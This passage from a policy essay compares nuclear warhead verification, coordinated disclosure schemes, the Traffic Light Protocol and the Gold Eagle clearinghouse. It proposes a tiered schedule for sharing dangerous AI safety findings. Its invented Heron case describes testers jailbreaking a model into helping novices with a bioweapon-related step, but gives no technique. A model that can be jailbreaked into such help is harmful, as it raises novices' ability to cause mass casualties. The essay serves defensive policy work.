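In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret in the first place. They based it on the *zero-knowledge proof*, a way to prove that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection could work:

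1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, for example from a missile in active service, where a fake would be useless to its owner.
2. The owner presents other warheads and claims that they are identical to it.
3. The owner privately prepares a set of detectors for each warhead, including the reference. Each set already contains the "negative" of the image that a genuine warhead would produce.
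4. The inspectors decide at random which set to place behind which warhead.
5. A machine fires neutrons through each warhead, and the detectors add the new image to the negative. If the two match, they cancel out.

The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons create bubbles that people can count, so there are no electronics to hack. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 bubbles per tube. If enough neutrons pass through one part of a genuine warhead to create 700, the owner puts 500 in that tube beforehand. A thicker part might create only 300, so its tube starts with 900. The inspectors see about 1,200 in both, give or take about 35 from chance, which is what they would see with no warhead there.

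An owner who brings a fake could prepare a negative to match the fake, but doesn't know where the inspectors will put it. If they put it behind the reference warhead, the images won't cancel. Philippe and colleagues show that the owner's chance of getting away with this in one test is at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of warheads, including the reference, and *β* is the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. With ten warheads and a *β* of 10%, the chance is 19%. If the inspectors repeat the test three times, with new preparations and independent results, it falls to about 0.7%. A failed test may also reveal part of the design, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

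#### What experiments have shown

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at Princeton with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They used seven detectors, one neutron energy and one viewing angle. When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the bubble counts varied no more than chance would predict. The test easily detected three fakes, made by reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube or removing one.

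The fourth fake, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a result at least as unusual as this fake's about 1.3% of the time. The inspectors could repeat the test to be surer, or agree on a stricter standard. The experiment shows that the basic idea works, but Philippe and colleagues wrote that they still needed to test it with nuclear materials, other neutron energies and a fuller range of fakes.

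Other researchers have studied neutrons at energies that particular materials absorb strongly, which makes materials easier to tell apart. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) tested this approach in computer simulations with objects such as a hollow sphere. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a method that adds a filter to the beam to disguise the measurement. Inspectors might work out the combined mass and composition of the warhead part and the filter, but one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make that information useless. The method was designed for plutonium parts from a weapon that its owner has already dismantled.

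All the comparison methods depend on a genuine reference. If the owner has substituted a fake, the inspectors will approve every fake that matches it. The methods also work only for the narrow question of whether two objects are the same, and only if warheads of one type stay alike for years.

AI regulators sometimes need to know only whether a company is selling the same model that an institute tested, and a cryptographic proof can help answer that. But if they want to know whether a new model is dangerous, they have no safe reference model to compare it with, and two models with different weights may be equally dangerous. Disarmament would also be harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons, because destroying a genuine warhead leaves a country with one fewer, while a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have another copy elsewhere.

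## How tiered access to AI safety findings could work, and the objections

The test-ban organisation gives its data to different users on different terms, and a non-profit lets vetted applicants see the hazardous part of the protein-design study. Governments could handle findings about AI models similarly, through *tiered access*, in which more sensitive information goes to fewer, vetted recipients under stricter conditions. The idea is easy to support in general, but disagreements arise over who should get which information and when.

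### Six decisions

Proposals for tiered access differ in what they grade. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) grades AI systems. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously, while only vetted organisations could use models near the frontier. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades how far outside evaluators can look into a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

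Both schemes cover access to models, but not what should happen to the findings afterwards. Grading whole reports would be simplest, but all of AISI's Zero Energy results would then have been kept secret because of the transcripts. Grading each layer of a report separately makes more sense.

The next decision is who grades the findings. The people who ran a test understand it best, but they may exaggerate a danger they discovered. The developer may play the danger down, and a security agency may want to keep the finding for its own use. A mixed panel would be fairer but slower.

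Governments could choose recipients by nationality, as the American export ban did, or by whether they can keep the findings secret and put them to good use. Recipients also need permission to act on the findings. If a health ministry learns that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals but isn't allowed to tell the hospitals, the warning is wasted.

Each restricted finding also needs a date or an event that moves it to a more open tier, such as a finished repair or the release of an equally capable open-weight model. If the default is secrecy until somebody acts, a finding may stay secret for years because everybody is busy. Someone also has to hear appeals, perhaps from a scientist who wants to publish or a country that asked for a report and didn't get it.

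### One office for dangerous findings

The most detailed plan for handling findings about AI models is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (June 2024). O'Brien, Ee and colleagues adapted it from the way security researchers report software flaws, and revised it through interviews with 66 experts.

Suppose a university team finds that a model can attack power grids. Under the plan, the team would tell the developer and a *coordinator*, a single government office that receives such reports. The coordinator would pass the report to the agency responsible for that kind of danger, which would check it and organise a defence with companies. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, find out.

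O'Brien and colleagues wanted grades that lead directly to a decision, like the "Track", "Attend" and "Act" grades in one system for software flaws. They also warned that words alone aren't enough, because one official might take a "high" danger to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000. For reporting deadlines, they cited two American rules on cyber incidents. One gives companies that run critical infrastructure 72 hours to report, and the other gives federal agencies one hour.

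The office would be cheap. One estimate is that 15 people could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

The plan has two large gaps for an international programme. It covers only the United States, although it names China and Britain as the next priorities. O'Brien and colleagues also noticed that nobody could settle a dispute between a company and its outside evaluator over how serious a finding was, but they didn't propose a body to do so. In addition, the 2023 executive order that already required some of this reporting was revoked when the administration changed in January 2025.

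### Coloured labels

Computer security teams have a much simpler system. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from an international association of incident-response teams, consists of four labels that a sender can put on a message:

- *Red* is for the individual recipients only.
- *Amber* allows recipients to tell people in their organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
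- *Green* allows sharing within a professional community, but not on public channels.
- *Clear* allows sharing with anyone.

The sender picks the label, and recipients must ask the sender before sharing more widely than it allows. No committee is involved, so labelling takes seconds. FIRST (2022) made the current version official in August 2022. Its users extend well beyond a few rich allies. Bangladesh's government incident team, for example, publishes the standard on its website.

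The labels work because the people who use them mostly trust each other. The protocol, which FIRST describes as "not a formal classification scheme", has no rules on encryption, so a recipient could keep a red message on a badly protected laptop. It also does not override freedom-of-information laws, which were one of the obstacles to sharing the bird flu papers. Labels have no expiry date, and a recipient who thinks a label is too strict can only ask the sender to reconsider.

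A bigger problem is that the protocol lets senders restrict information to protect an organisation's reputation. This makes sense for a bank that has just lost customer data, since it might otherwise tell nobody. But an AI company could use the same rule to hide a bad test result.

### Gold Eagle

The United States launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, many of them found by AI, on 14 July 2026. The June White House order that set up the classified hacking benchmark had also required the clearinghouse.

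Anyone can report a flaw through an online platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Officials remove duplicates, check that the flaws are real, decide which are most urgent, and send the information to software makers and the people who run vulnerable systems. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages the programme, and officials said AI models including Anthropic's Mythos would search for flaws.

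Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse coordinates repairs but doesn't order them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised companies to check their legal position before joining, because the law that protects them from liability and keeps their reports confidential was due to expire on 30 September. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

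Gold Eagle accepts reports of flaws in ordinary software, so a tester who finds that a model can help make a toxin would have to report it elsewhere. It is also a US program. The White House (2026) described the recipients as defenders across the federal government and the private sector, and the June order doesn't mention foreign recipients. If an American model finds a flaw in German software, the German company needs to know first. Schlangen (2026), in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw, Who Decides*, asked who decides who is told.

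The US government now also has a larger role in choosing who may use the strongest models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of cyber programme partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

The three systems make the six decisions quite differently:

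| Decision | Coordinated disclosure | Traffic Light Protocol | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to grade | Dangerous abilities of AI models | Any message | Software flaws |
| Who grades | A government office | The sender | Federal agencies |
| Who receives | Agencies and companies that can respond | Whoever the sender chooses | Software makers, federal agencies, private defenders |
| What they may do | Check the danger and prepare | Share as far as the label allows | Repair the flaw |
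| When it opens | After defenders have had time to respond | When the sender agrees | Through the existing process for disclosing flaws |
| Who hears appeals | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody named in the order |

### An invented case

The following case is invented, including the company, the numbers and the rules. An AI safety institute tests Heron, a model that an American company sells around the world. It recruits 60 volunteers with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that needs the same skills as one step in making a biological weapon. Of the 30 who can use Heron, 18 succeed, compared with 6 of the 30 who have only the internet. The testers have to use a jailbreak to get Heron to help.

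The institute gives each part of the report a provisional grade on the day it finishes, and two outside assessors confirm or change the grades within 72 hours. The parts then go out on a fixed schedule:

| Day | Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer | The full report, including the jailbreak and transcripts |
| 3 | Two allied institutes with biologists and secure computers | The jailbreak and test design, so they can repeat the test |
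| 10 | All governments | The model's name, the general kind of danger, its grade, whether the developer has blocked the jailbreak, and advice on what to do |
| 30 | The public | The success rates, an outline of the test, what the developer has fixed, whether the other institutes agree, and a list of what the institute is withholding |
| 120 | Vetted researchers in any country | The jailbreak and test design, unless the assessors find a specific reason to wait |

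The transcripts have no release date, because the biology in them will still be dangerous when Heron is obsolete. A panel has to review them every year and give a reason for keeping them secret.

The developer comes first because only the developer can block the jailbreak for every customer at once. The allied institutes come next so that they can catch a mistake before nearly 200 governments act on it. The institutes won't have finished a full trial by day 10, but they can check whether the jailbreak works and whether Heron's advice is correct.

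Day 10 is the hardest date to set. A notice to every government will probably leak, so the institute leaves out the jailbreak and doesn't identify the laboratory task. But if the developer hasn't blocked the jailbreak by then, attackers will know where to look from the model's name alone. If the institute waits for a fix, though, the developer can delay the warning indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer ask for one extra week and then send the notice regardless. Governments can use it to restrict Heron, or to ask DNA makers to check orders more carefully.

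The public learns that Heron tripled the volunteers' success rate but not which task they did, because an attacker who knew the task would know which step no longer needs an expert.

Suppose someone else posts the same jailbreak online on day 6. Keeping it secret would now mainly hurt defenders, so the institute sends it to every major developer that afternoon and warns all governments four days early. It still withholds the transcripts, since the post doesn't contain them.

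A developer may also appeal on the grounds that the harmless task was easier than the real one and the grade is therefore too high. Three judges, chosen beforehand by the programme's members, have five days to decide. The schedule continues during the appeal so that developers don't appeal just to gain time.

The American government might also tell the developer to stop cooperating. The institute could still send its warnings, because it tested the version sold to the public. If it had tested an unreleased model under contract, it might have been unable to tell anyone.

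O'Brien and colleagues worked through a similar case involving only American agencies. In their scenario, academics discover that a tool can design viable viruses, and other developers could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Government laboratories check the finding, and DNA makers use those months to develop screening that doesn't rely on resemblance to known pathogens. Foreign DNA makers would need the same head start, since an attacker could order from any of them.

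### Objections and replies

Tiered access can exclude countries that bear the risk. A Kenyan hospital could be attacked by a model that Kenya's AI safety institute never got to test. The programme can partly address this objection by sending every government the part of a finding that it can act on, and by admitting institutes to higher tiers based on their security and expertise. Richer members could pay for secure computers for other members, or let foreign scientists use their own. But some governments might use a finding to attack others, and no membership rule will satisfy both those governments and their neighbours.

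Another worry is that restricted findings would divide research into blocs. A British evaluator who has read secret transcripts may be unable to answer a Chinese co-author's questions about elicitation, and the awkwardness may eventually end their collaboration. Keeping the restricted tier small would only partly solve this, as would a common danger scale, which lets institutes compare grades when they can't exchange details. However, countries already keep some AI findings secret from one another, without a duty to warn anyone.

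Fewer scientists can also check a restricted result. Thousands of people might find a mistake in a public paper, but only two allied institutes can review a restricted one, and they may share the original team's assumptions. The institute can publish a fingerprint of the full report on day 30, as a company might for its model weights, so that readers can confirm nobody has rewritten the report when it comes out. Until then, governments should be more hesitant to base permanent laws on a restricted finding than on a public one.

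Companies and governments may claim that a finding is hazardous when it is only embarrassing. The fixed dates in the Heron case are the main protection against this, because the information is released unless someone gives a specific reason to keep it secret. The graders should have to choose that reason from a short list that doesn't include reputation, and publish how often they use each one. If one company accounts for most of the restrictions, outsiders can at least ask why. Someone who lies about the reason may still go undetected for a while.

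More recipients make a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with ten recipients and 14% with three. In the Heron case, only three outside organisations get the jailbreak in the first month. A trusted channel may also prevent some leaks, because O'Brien and colleagues point out that people with nowhere safe to report a danger may announce it in public.

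The last objection is that grading is too slow for AI. The bird flu board deliberated for five and a half weeks, about a third of the four months that open-weight models may need to catch up. Software flaws call for an even faster response, and one expert quoted in GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* wants defenders to sort and prioritise them at machine speed. A provisional label solves most of this problem because the first warning can go out before anyone debates the grade. O’Brien and colleagues also suggest giving known evaluators an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

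Gradual change is harder to handle than sudden change. If each of ten new versions of Heron raises the volunteers' success rate by 4 percentage points, the total gain is as large as in the invented case, but no single version looks alarming. Graders should therefore compare each model with what people could do without AI, rather than with the previous model.

### What the borrowed systems had that AI lacks

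The American government paid for the bird flu research, so it could attach conditions to its grants, but private companies own most of the secrets about advanced AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer planned to tell governments about models with critical capabilities but would decide for itself what to share. The developer also did not commit to publishing its evaluation reports. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared leaks and damage to their reputations, and weren't sure whether antitrust law allowed them to share test results with each other.

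AI findings are also much easier to copy. Anyone can copy a jailbreak in a second and use it from a phone, whereas an inspector who has seen a warhead can't take it home, and someone with the recipe for a virus still needs a laboratory. The programme can expel a careless member but can't get the file back, so it should let most recipients study dangerous material on computers it controls instead of sending them copies.

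The third difference is that no treaty obliges anyone to disclose findings about AI. Members of the World Meteorological Organization have promised to share essential data, and nuclear inspectors have rights under signed agreements. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the American framework for testing these abilities only invites developers to take part. The EU's code of practice for AI developers sets requirements on access for outside evaluators, but giving evaluators access is different from warning other countries about what they find.

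A voluntary programme therefore has to offer companies something in return for their reports. Early warnings about weaknesses in other companies' models might be enough, because the same jailbreak often works on several models. A company that reported nothing would hear about such a jailbreak only when all governments did. Early warnings would give a company little reason to report findings that embarrass it and don't concern the others, so governments would need to make reporting those a legal duty.

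### Three designs for an international programme

An international programme could *limit itself to open topics*. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists such topics for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Guest and Williams looked for subjects that were unlikely to help a rival build more dangerous AI or to reveal how advanced a country's AI was. Their list includes lessons from regulation, red lines, ways that accidents could happen, methods for detecting abnormal model behaviour, and even technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system escape human control.

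This design could include China from the start, and it needs no secure computers or vetting. It suits people whose priority is contact between rivals. But it would leave out the Heron finding, and its members would learn of the danger from the news. Guest and Williams deliberately left open how much benefit is worth giving up to avoid leaks, so they offer their list as a guide to safer topics and don't argue against discussing others.

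The second design has *an open core and a restricted annex*. All members would share standards, software and results on public models, and vetted members would also exchange dangerous details under a schedule like the one for Heron. Thurnherr's three classes of information suggest a similar split, as does Canada's proposal for openness by default with exceptions for jailbreaks and weapons datasets.

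This design offers the most because countries outside the annex still get warnings, but it is also the hardest to run. It needs graders, judges, secure computers and a budget, and members would argue constantly about who belongs in the annex. Officials might also move awkward findings into the annex until the open core contained little of interest. Members could limit this by requiring a new vote to keep any finding there past its release date.

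The third design is *a closed group of allies*. Members could exchange full transcripts quickly, using the laws and secure networks they already have for sharing intelligence. American security agencies already work with some allies on related rules. In 2026, they and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands issued guidance on handling reports of software flaws, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. The design appeals to officials who worry most about China, and it fits fairly well with Kerry's wish to review the most advanced models with allies.

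A closed group excludes China's scientists and loses the trust of most of the world. It also depends heavily on the United States, without which it would have few unreleased models to test. The United States shut its allies out of two models in June 2026 and interrupted British testing in the autumn. Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes allies reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy.

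The open core and annex is the best of the three for dangerous findings, and governments can build it in stages. The International Network already has much of an open core. A few allies could set up the annex themselves, provided they first commit to warning every government by a fixed deadline. Without that commitment, the allies would be a closed group, and other governments could count on seeing only what it published.
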